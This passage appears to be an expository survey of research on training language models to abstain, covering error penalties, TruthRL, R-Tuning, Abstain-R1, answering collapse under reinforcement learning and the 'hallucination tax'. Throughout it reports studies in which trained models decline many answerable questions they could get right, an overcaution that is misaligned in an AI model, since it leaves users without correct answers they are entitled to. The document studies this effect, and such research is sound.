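All these successful algorithms make only finitely many errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let errors continue forever but limit the share of steps at which they occur. They prove that for every rate above zero, some collection requires exactly that rate. For one such collection, an algorithm can succeed if up to 10% of its outputs are wrong in the long run, but no algorithm can succeed at a lower rate, however narrow its range of outputs.

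Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth, however. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection for which an algorithm can succeed with finitely many errors, but its outputs have zero density, and no algorithm can guarantee a higher density even with unlimited errors. For another collection, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

The differences between error rates arise only for uncountable collections, which contain too many languages for even an infinite list. For countable collections, finitely many errors are enough to reach the best possible density of 1/2. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, because each program is a finite piece of text. The hierarchy is therefore weak evidence that a real model must keep hallucinating to say new and true things.

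### From the theorems to trained models

One part of the theory carries over fairly directly. When the data fit both a narrow account of the world and a broad one, a model that never risks a falsehood can say only what both accounts allow. The less the two accounts overlap, the more truths the model may miss. They overlap a great deal for equally spaced numbers and very little for All and Stop-500.

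The theorems on breadth assume the worst case. In the number languages, 500 true statements in a row give no evidence about whether the next one is true, because the adversary can choose any stopping point. Real text has regularities that a model can use to judge which extrapolations are more likely, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that practical methods should use them. A trained model may therefore miss fewer truths through caution than the worst case implies, at least where it judges likelihood well.

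The positive results also allow unlimited time. "Finitely many errors" could mean a trillion, and the generator cannot detect which error was its last. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number of examples is enough when the list of languages is finite, but the general theorem for infinite lists gives no such limit. An algorithm could satisfy that theorem and still be wrong the entire time people used it.

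The game also has no rewards from which the generator could learn when a risk is worthwhile. A power of 10 counts as much as any other true string, although in practice a new explanation for a laboratory result may be worth thousands of routine facts. The theorems therefore can't establish the right error penalty, or whether actual post-training makes models' output less varied.

Finally, the generator cannot express degrees of confidence. It either outputs 501 as a member of K or leaves it out, whereas a trained model could offer 501 as a guess.

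## How many correct answers does training to abstain cost?

Training a model to abstain makes it withhold some answers that would have been correct. Researchers can measure this loss by comparing the trained model with the model before training, or with a copy trained the same way but with no reward for abstaining. The two comparisons can give different results, because training on questions and answers often improves the answers too.

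### Two ways to train a model to abstain

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, uses supervised fine-tuning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that collects 256 responses from the model to each training question. It labels the question "I don't know" if none of the responses is right, and otherwise keeps the correct answer as the label. The model then learns to predict these labels. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that keeps the correct answer for every question and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model got the question right before training. They counted "unsure" as an abstention, although a user would still see the answer.

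Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning in which a right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This error penalty of 1 sets the answer threshold at 50%.

TruthRL's training algorithm samples several responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model gives one right answer, three wrong answers and one abstention. The average score is −0.4, so the algorithm reinforces the abstention and, more strongly, the right answer. If three answers are instead right and one wrong, the average is +0.4 and abstaining becomes less likely. TruthRL therefore trains a model both to answer correctly and to abstain.

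### The cost depends on the comparison

Wei and colleagues also trained models with a score of −1 for both errors and abstentions, so abstaining scored no better than a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of all questions that each model answered correctly and incorrectly, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The models answered without access to documents.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, right | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong | Llama-3.1-8B, right | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong |
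|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the released model) | 22.7 | 61.4 | 32.1 | 53.1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 24.8 | 75.2 |
| R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 19.9 | 33.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scores −1 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| TruthRL, abstention scores 0 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 31.0 | 20.5 |

After TruthRL training, Qwen's accuracy was 4.1 points lower than the released model's, and Llama's was 1.1 points lower. Compared with reinforcement learning that gave the models no reason to abstain, TruthRL left Qwen 10.0 points lower and Llama 5.7. The second comparison better measures how much the reward for abstaining reduces accuracy, since only the reward differs.

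When the models could consult retrieved documents, the two comparisons gave opposite results for Llama. TruthRL raised Llama's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4%, but this was still below the 52.2% reached by the version with no reason to abstain.

R-Tuning eliminated far more correct answers when there were no documents. It cut Qwen's correct answers by more than half, even though it used the label "I don't know" only for questions that the model had failed 256 times. The model must have learned to abstain on questions it could answer too. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) suggests why. It found that models tend to respond to unfamiliar questions the way their fine-tuning data labelled unfamiliar examples. A question can seem unfamiliar even when the model would get it right. Some of Llama's loss has another cause, since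 ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers also lowered its accuracy by 7.3 points.

The proportional loss of right answers was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. With no reason to abstain, Qwen got 13.2% of these questions right and 84.8% wrong. With TruthRL it got 3.6% right and 5.3% wrong, so its right answers fell by almost three-quarters. On Natural Questions, which are mostly simpler, they fell by about a quarter. Llama's right answers fell by 50% on MuSiQue and 8% on Natural Questions. A 50% threshold should have this effect, because on questions where most attempts fail, it also withholds most of the right answers.

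On MuSiQue, Qwen trained with TruthRL gave 9.6 fewer right answers and 79.5 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the model with no incentive to abstain. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but the laboratory from the earlier example should prefer the model that guesses.

### Learning to recognise unanswerable questions

A developer can also teach a model to abstain by training it on questions that have no answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) include a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a mixture in which roughly 30% of the questions were unanswerable.

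On an unanswerable question, the model scored 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for identifying what was missing. On an answerable question, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. Abstaining on an answerable question therefore scored lower than answering it wrongly, the reverse of an error penalty. Any response could also earn a point for following the required format.

On Abstain-Test, the researchers' own benchmark, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. The abstention rate rose from 9.4% to 68.1% on unanswerable questions, but only from 18.8% to 20.4% on answerable ones. A model can therefore learn to abstain much more often and still answer more questions correctly.

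But the same training without unanswerable questions raised accuracy to 67.5%, about 10 points higher. That model almost never abstained, even when a question had no answer. As with TruthRL, abstention training can leave a model with fewer correct answers than other training would have, even if the model answers as many correctly as it did before.

When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for mistaken abstentions, these abstentions rose to 36.2% and accuracy fell to 46.1%, below where the model had started. Their result therefore shows that a developer who knows which training questions have answers can use that knowledge to limit the loss of correct answers, not that an error penalty is harmless.

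Abstain-Test draws on the same sources as the training data. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark the model had not seen in training, accuracy rose only from 52.9% to 53.3%, far less than on Abstain-Test. Abstentions on unanswerable questions still rose by 10 points, so some of the abstaining behaviour carried over.

### Abstaining far from the training data

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, tested models on questions about the video game Minecraft. They wrote 700 questions answerable from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and another 300 about features documented only later, such as copper horse armour. For each question, a search system gave the model five passages from that version of the wiki, and the model could also use its own knowledge.

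Two of the models were trained with Trust-Align, a form of preference training that teaches a model to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. The table compares them with the models they were trained from. All figures are percentages, and the accuracy scores give half credit for partly correct answers.

| Measure | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
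| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 35.7 | 89.3 | 57.0 | 89.7 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 49.1 | 22.7 | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions attempted | 50.3 | 52.2 | 60.5 | 57.4 |

Accuracy fell by more than half, mostly because the models abstained. The 3B model declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The original model had answered 43.2% of those correctly, which accounts for about 24 of the 26 percentage points lost. The 7B model declined 401. Its original version had answered 52.4% of those correctly, which accounts for 30 of the 33 points lost.

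Accuracy on attempted questions changed little, but the trained models attempted fewer and somewhat easier questions than the originals. The original 3B model scored about 57% (calculated by subtraction) on the questions that its trained version attempted, while the trained version scored 52%. For the 7B models, the figures are about 65% and 57%. The trained models therefore also answered slightly worse, but this reduced the number of correct answers much less than abstention did.

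The trained models were poor at selecting which answerable questions to decline. If the original models had withheld the same number of answers at random, they would have scored about 21% and 25%, almost the same as the trained models. The training did help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, since the trained models declined about 57% of answerable questions and 89% of unanswerable ones.

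Trust-Align's stricter rule explains some of these abstentions, because Thakur and colleagues also accepted answers from a model's own knowledge. But the search system had found the passage behind the question in 91% of cases, so missing passages can explain only a small part of the loss. However, a passage may support an answer without stating it.

Abstain-R1 lost less accuracy on this test, scoring 44.9% against the original model's 49.1%, and it abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions. Much of the change in abstention came from the prompt. When Thakur and colleagues gave the original model Abstain-R1's prompt without any training, it abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%.

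Abstain-R1's accuracy rose by 8.4 points on questions from familiar sources, barely changed on an unseen benchmark, and fell by 4.2 points on Minecraft questions with retrieved passages, which its training had not included. Three tests with different prompts and formats can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that results on questions close to the training data may understate the loss of correct answers elsewhere.

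### Separating better answers from better abstentions

Any single score sets the value of an abstention relative to right and wrong answers. In accuracy, an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer, while in the share of questions answered wrongly, it counts the same as a right one. Wei and colleagues subtract the share of wrong answers from accuracy, which puts an abstention halfway between the two. Even withholding answers at random can change such a score.

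Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing risk at equal coverage, as described earlier, and they divide that risk into two parts. Answering ability is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, as a share of the questions the model still answers. Distinguishing ability is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. The relation is exact:

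risk = initial error rate ÷ coverage − answering ability − (1 − coverage) ÷ coverage × distinguishing ability

The imaginary model from the first section got 60 of 100 questions right. At 70% coverage it withheld 30 answers, of which 24 were wrong, so its distinguishing ability was 80%. That left 16 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 23%. If training also corrected 5 of those errors, answering ability would be 5/70, or about 7%, and risk would fall to 11/70, or about 16%, even though the model was no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

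The researchers applied this to TruthRL with three models and three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared it with the original models plus a filter, which withheld the answers with the lowest confidence until coverage matched. They tried three measures of confidence:

- **The probability of the answer's words.** Of the answers that this filter withheld, 59.5% were wrong.
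- **The model's own judgement.** The researchers asked the model whether its answer was true. This filter's withheld answers were wrong 74.8% of the time.
- **Agreement between repeated answers.** The model answered ten more times, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Here 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong.

The figure for TruthRL was 84.3%. TruthRL chose which answers to withhold about as well as the best filter applied to a model with no abstention training. Its advantage was in answering ability, where it averaged 5.1% and was positive in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

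Averaged over the nine combinations, TruthRL withheld about six answers per 100 questions that the original model would have got right and corrected about three wrong ones, for a net loss of about three right answers. Training for accuracy alone gained between 2.4 and 5.9 right answers per 100 questions, so TruthRL produced between five and nine fewer than that alternative.

### Changing the reward barely changes coverage

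If a model trained with TruthRL abstains too often for a particular use, a developer might try lowering the reward for abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, and the model's answer has probability p of being right. Answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > r, which means p must exceed (1 + r)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the share of questions answered should fall noticeably with each increase.

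Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with these three rewards. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than 5 points across the rewards. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, for example, it was 79.1%, 78.1% and 76.7%. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage varied by about 7 points, but the model answered most often when the reward for abstaining was highest, which is the opposite of the expected effect.

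A further experiment with Qwen2.5-7B tested rewards for abstaining that were closer to the score for a wrong answer. The model answered nearly every question when the reward was −1, which meant abstaining scored no better than a wrong answer. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, and raising the reward further made little consistent difference.

A reward of −0.9 corresponds to a threshold of 5%, the same as the laboratory's. A developer who trained a model for that laboratory might expect it to withhold only the least likely hypotheses. In this experiment, such a model abstained about as readily as one trained for a 50% threshold. The cost of abstention training therefore depends on how the training behaves as well as on the error penalty, and choosing the right penalty may not be enough to preserve moderately likely answers. (In some other experiments, models stopped answering altogether.)

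### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

Zhang and colleagues propose separating answering from abstaining. In their method, TAPS, reinforcement learning first trains the model only to answer correctly. A filter outside the model then selects which answers to show. Their most consistent filter was a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer was right from the model's internal activity.

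They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a variant of reinforcement learning that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. The table gives the average percentage of its answers that each approach got wrong. Within a row, all three answered the same share of questions.

| Abstention method | Its own risk | Original model with filter | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
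| TruthRL, abstention scores 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on a model that had received no further training, so they gave fewer right answers than necessary at that coverage. TruthRL did better than the filter alone and came close to TAPS. Across all three abstention rewards, TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its advantage averaged 1.5 points. That advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the one model built for written-out reasoning. On the other two models, TruthRL's average risk was 0.3 points lower than TAPS's.

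TAPS is therefore useful more for the control it gives developers than for its accuracy. Its model answers every question, and a developer can show more of those answers by lowering the filter's threshold. When a TruthRL model abstains, it produces no answer to show, so adding a filter can only reduce the number of questions it answers.

This flexibility is useful only if the filter ranks the answers well. Accuracy training can weaken a model's own confidence signals, and the researchers had to refit the classifier to compensate. They also trained and tested every model and classifier on questions from the same dataset. The test questions were new, but they asked for the same kinds of fact. To help the laboratory, a filter would have to recognise promising hypotheses about a result unlike those in its training data, which is harder than ranking answers to trivia questions.

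## Does an error penalty remove an ability or only hide it?

When training makes a model withhold correct answers, forcing it to answer can show whether it could still have given them. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Abstention as an Action* on models that had almost completely stopped answering under an error penalty, and they explain mathematically why a penalty can have such an extreme effect.

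### The choice to answer as a switch

Che and colleagues treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a switch with an adjustable setting, v. The probability of answering, p, is 1/(1 + e^−v). It is 50% when v is 0, about 88% when v is 2, and close to zero when v is far below zero. Training moves v in whichever direction raises the expected score, by an amount proportional to:

p(1 − p) × m

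Here m is the expected score for answering. With an error penalty of 4.5, the answer threshold is about 82%. If the model's answer has a 95% chance of being right, m is 0.95 − 4.5 × 0.05 = 0.725, so training raises v. If the chance is 25%, m is 0.25 − 4.5 × 0.75 = −3.125, so training lowers v. If each question had its own switch, the model would learn to answer the first question and decline the second, as the developer intended.

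But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so different questions partly share a switch. Suppose 80 of 100 training questions have a 25% chance of a right answer and the other 20 have a 95% chance. If all 100 depend on one setting, the average m is 0.8 × (−3.125) + 0.2 × 0.725 = −2.355. Training then lowers v for every question, including the 20 that are worth answering. In the researchers' fuller model, the setting also varies with the language model's confidence in its answer, but only within limits, so a large enough drop in the shared part still turns the switch off for every question.

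### Why the pull back to the original model fails

Developers often add a second force to reinforcement learning, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. They measure how far the model has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and subtract β times that amount from the score. This might seem enough to stop a model that answers nearly everything from ending up answering nothing. But when Che and colleagues work out its effect on the switch, it contains the same factor as the push from the score:

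change in v ∝ p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here v₀ is the original setting. As the model stops answering, p(1 − p) approaches zero, and so do both forces. The table gives the results for the mixture of 100 questions, with β = 0.01 and a model that originally answered 88% of the time.

| Probability of answering | p(1 − p) | Push from the score | Pull towards the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | −0.249 | 0 |
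| 50% | 0.250 | −0.589 | +0.0050 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.023 | +0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | −0.00024 | +0.000011 |

Training always pushes the model away from answering much more strongly than it pushes it back. The model therefore keeps drifting towards never answering, though more and more slowly, and almost nothing reverses the drift.

The KL penalty for giving up every answer is also limited. For this model the KL divergence comes to 2.12, which subtracts only 0.02 points when β is 0.01, while answering 88% of the questions loses about 2.1 points per question. In one calibration by Che and colleagues, β would have to exceed 0.116 before the original behaviour scored better than abstaining on every question, and typical values are between 0.001 and 0.05. Developers don't normally use the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which would grow without limit as the answers disappeared and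 so would preserve some of them.

The collapse depends on three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, the questions must share a readout with a limited range, and abstaining must be a separate action that the model can take instead of answering. In the researchers' model, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. (Their own remedy removes the third, by making the model answer everything and report its confidence.)

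A developer might not notice the collapse by looking at the training score. In the example, the average score starts at about −2.1 and rises towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like improvement. The best policy would answer only the 20 good questions and score 0.145. The theory predicts that the model will eventually start answering again, as the readout learns to separate the good questions from the rest, but this can take far longer than a normal training run.

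### How any penalty can become a penalty of one

Training algorithms like TruthRL's compare each response's score with its group's average. They often then divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Che and colleagues show that this division can cancel the effect of the penalty's size.

Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. With a penalty of 4.5, the average reward is −0.5625 and the standard deviation is about 1.49, so the wrong answer's normalised score is −2.65. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, which gives the same normalised score. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65.

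When the model answers a question less than about once per group, nearly every group that contains an answer has this form. Right and wrong answers then have equal and opposite effects whatever the penalty, so the answer threshold becomes 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, training would encourage an answer with a 60% chance of being right, although the intended threshold was 82%. The threshold can also be higher than intended. If the laboratory from the earlier example set a penalty of 0.05 to get unlikely hypotheses, the threshold would still be 50% on any question the model rarely answered.

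*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, normalisation favours abstaining even when it scores only slightly better than a wrong answer. With seven wrong answers at −1 and one abstention, the abstention's normalised score is +2.65 whether its original score was 0 or −0.9. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw coverage drop abruptly when the score for abstaining was only slightly above that for a wrong answer.

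### Forcing a model to answer after the collapse

Che and colleagues tested their account on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with short factual questions. They chose the training questions to meet the first condition. The model initially got the right answer 15–35% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. The error penalty was 4.5. Each response had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for declining, so they could directly read the probability of answering and could force an answer by supplying the first symbol. They used an algorithm without group normalisation, which rules out group normalisation as the cause.

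They then measured the probability of answering on 500 other questions that the model originally answered with high accuracy. The table gives the median probability, based on three runs for the smaller model and one for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. In the control runs, the scores on the low-accuracy questions had no effect on training.

| Training | Start | After 10 steps | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, error penalty | 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.008 | At most 0.00002 |
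| 1.5B, control | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, error penalty | 0.555 | Close to 0 | 1.0 |
| 7B, control | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

The 1.5B model almost entirely stopped answering within ten steps, but it could still answer correctly when forced to. The researchers forced 256 answers to each question at several points in training, and average accuracy was 95.9%, 96.5%, 96.7% and finally 93.9%. The last figure may reflect a slight loss of ability, but a drop of about three points can't explain why nearly all the answers disappeared. For 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, the researchers could also show with 95% confidence that accuracy stayed above the 82% threshold at every check, so the model should still have answered them under the penalty.

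In the control runs, the low-accuracy questions no longer affected training, and the model kept answering. Those questions had therefore made it decline the others in the penalty runs, as expected with a shared switch. At the end of the penalty runs, the gradient from the score was 0 and the pull towards the original model was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the gradient from the score was 108.

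The theory also suggests why the answers survived. Training changes the content of answers mostly while the model is still giving them, and this model stopped answering almost at once. A penalty that let the model keep answering for longer, and losing points for its mistakes, might change the answers more.

The 7B model abstained more often from the start. It answered 91% of its answerable questions when the prompt gave no option to abstain, but only 51% when the prompt offered one. After its collapse, the median probability stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 with no change to the training. The recovery was partial, with the mean probability ending at 0.65, but it is still hard to reconcile with a lost ability because the model had given very few answers to relearn the facts from.

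These experiments cover one family of models, and the researchers chose the training mixture to make a collapse likely. They didn't test abstentions in free text, where the model has no fixed point at which to choose between answering and declining. The result is strong evidence that a penalty can hide facts a model knows well, but the 500 questions covered only such facts. A conclusion that a model reaches only 60% of the time might be easier to damage.

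### Collapse under more ordinary training

TruthRL also penalises errors, and its models kept answering. Che and colleagues give three reasons why this need not contradict their theory. TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so normalisation can't change it. Curated questions or retrieved documents may keep accuracy high enough that answering everything doesn't lose points. And where answering everything does lose points, a collapse would also produce a rising average score over a training run of normal length.

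The second reason may not cover every case. Without documents, the released Qwen2.5-7B got most of TruthRL's test questions wrong, so answering all of them would have lost points. Yet the trained model still answered almost a third of them. The training questions may have been easier, but if they weren't, something outside the theory must have limited the collapse.

One candidate is the batch size, the amount of data in each training step. Gao and colleagues applied TruthRL's scores to Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. Before this training, the model got 38.7% of the questions right and 55.3% wrong. With a batch size of 64, it soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. With batch sizes of 128 and 256, accuracy still fell early in training, but it fell less. A penalty of 1 can therefore make a model abstain on every question in an ordinary factual set, and whether it does may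 depend on the batch size, which doesn't change the score for a right answer.

The first condition is also common on hard questions. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard with an error penalty of 1. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. If the models abstained according to their confidence, training them on such questions with the same penalty would at first have pushed most of them to abstain more.

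Gao and colleagues avoid the collapse by letting the score for abstaining depend on the group. If at least one response to a question is right, an abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, an abstention scores +1. They also begin with a stage in which half the questions reward only right answers. On Natural Questions, this raised Llama's right answers from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut its wrong ones from 55.3% to 16.7%. However, the method protects fairly reliable answers better than ones the model rarely gets right. If the model gets a question right once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of groups of eight responses will contain no right answer, and training will reward abstaining in those groups.

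### Knowledge that a model never states

Forced answering can also underestimate what a model knows, because a model that answers wrongly may still hold the right information in its parameters. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then measured how often each model's signals ranked a right answer above a wrong one.

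Some of these signals were external, such as the probability that the model would generate the answer, or that it would call the answer true when asked. The internal signal came from a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity.

One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma-2-9B gave a probability of 76% to BMW, which makes an engine also called the B58. The example has two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, so there are eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put the right answer higher in three pairs, and asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five. The internal classifier ranked the right answer higher in all eight, even though the model had not generated "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

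Across the three models, the internal signal ranked answers better than any external one, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Gekhman and colleagues did not study error penalties, so their result doesn't show that abstention training hides knowledge in this way, but it does mean that poor forced answers are weak evidence that a penalty has erased something. The classifier could recognise these answers only because the researchers supplied them, which is easy when the question is who wrote a published book. Nobody can supply a hypothesis that nobody has proposed, so a model's ability to recognise it without ever producing it would be of little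 use.

### Puzzles and unfamiliar inferences

The best available evidence on inference comes from logic puzzles. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which knights tell the truth, knaves lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. With an error penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles by step 80 but only 10% of them by step 300, while it continued to abstain on over 95% of the harder ones.

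With these penalties, a model that answers everything needs an accuracy of about 95% or 91% to break even. A model trained without a penalty reached only 84%, so answering everything lost points, as in the first of Che and colleagues' conditions. The quick recovery on easier puzzles also suggests that the model had kept the ability to solve them, although it could have relearned some of it.

Mohamadi and colleagues then took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and asked it again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times in total. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four in five of the abstentions that became answers were right, so the model could still solve most of the puzzles it had declined.

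This differs from forcing the model to answer, because the model could keep abstaining until an attempt went well. A single forced attempt might have been less accurate. The test puzzles were also new examples of a familiar type, so solving them required less extrapolation than following a new line of thought would.

The same method helped less on difficult problems from a mathematics benchmark. Qwen3.5-4B trained with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% right on a single attempt and 90.3% with up to 16 attempts. A model trained without a penalty got 88.6% on a single attempt and 91.05% with a majority vote over 16, so the penalty had removed little of the ability to solve these problems.

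Training a model to abstain on factual questions can also make it abstain on reasoning tasks. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with TruthRL's scores on Natural Questions alone, its right answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, while its abstentions rose from 2.1% to 28.1%. On grade-school mathematics, right answers rose slightly, from 83.7% to 85.5%, so the training hadn't damaged reasoning in general. Most of the drop on BIG-Bench Hard probably came from the model withholding answers it could have gotten right, but the researchers didn't test this by forcing it to answer.

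A model can answer "Unknown" even after its written reasoning has reached the right answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined cases where models replied "Unknown" to reasoning questions that had an answer. An automatic classifier found the right answer in the written reasoning in 40.6% of these cases, and no clear conclusion in only 22.1%. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean", models chose that word about as often, so the extra option in the prompt was causing some of the abstentions.

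However, those hidden conclusions may not have been very reliable. If the remaining 37.3% of the reasoning pointed to the wrong answer, only about 52% of the conclusions were right, little better than chance on a true-or-false question. Asking again often didn't produce an answer either, since models abstained on all three further attempts in 66.1% of cases.

Other models mostly decline questions they can't answer. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* reports on a model that had learned to abstain when retrieved documents didn't contain the answer. Its forced answers were mostly wrong, so its abstentions probably reflect missing evidence more than a suppressed ability. Che and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately tested questions that the original model could answer.

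A brief literature search found no study that forced a model to answer unfamiliar questions that require inference both before and after abstention training. Researchers could adapt the Paris experiment to do this. They could fine-tune a model on the distances to City 50337 and check how often it correctly names the country the city is in. They could then train the model with an error penalty on unrelated questions and force it to name the country again.

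## What happens when training rewards correct answers and does not penalise guessing?

An error penalty can push a model to stop answering, but much of the reinforcement learning used to improve reasoning has none. A right answer scores 1 and everything else, including an abstention, scores 0. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question: one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. The average score is 0.125, so an algorithm that compares each response with the average reinforces the right answer and discourages the other seven equally. If none of the eight is right, they all score 0 and the question has no effect on training. An abstention never scores above average, so this training never directly encourages one.

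### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used this kind of reward to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They told the models in every question to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Then they tested the models on questions that have no answer.

After training, all four models abstained less often on all three test sets. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems checked by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax. In one test problem, someone writes consecutive numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The problem gives the average of the remaining numbers but not where the sequence starts. A model with the ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and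 answered 37.

To restore abstention, Shi and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, rewrite solvable problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for abstaining on them. The table compares models trained without and with them. SelfAware contains factual questions with no known answer, and the last two columns are solvable mathematics. All figures are percentages.

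| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The smallest model did not abstain reliably until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. The largest accuracy losses were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so 10 points there is four problems. Accuracy on three other mathematics benchmarks changed by at most 4 points. Accuracy fell further when a higher share of the training problems were unanswerable. When half were, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, though this may be partly because it had half as many solvable problems to learn from.

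The rise on SelfAware is striking because the added problems were all mathematical. But Shi and colleagues didn't test the models on factual questions that do have answers, so the models may have learned to recognise unanswerable questions, or they may have started abstaining on factual questions in general, as the Minecraft models did on many questions they could have answered.

The restored abstention may also depend on the instruction in the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to abstain, including such an instruction in half of the training prompts. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model stopped abstaining on unanswerable questions altogether.

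### Which stages of training reduce abstention

A wider survey of the problem comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, and tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The questions fall into six groups:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question assumes something false;
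- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing its weight. The benchmark counts a response as an abstention if it points this out, expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question, so a model can abstain and still give a conditional answer. Another language model judges the responses, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

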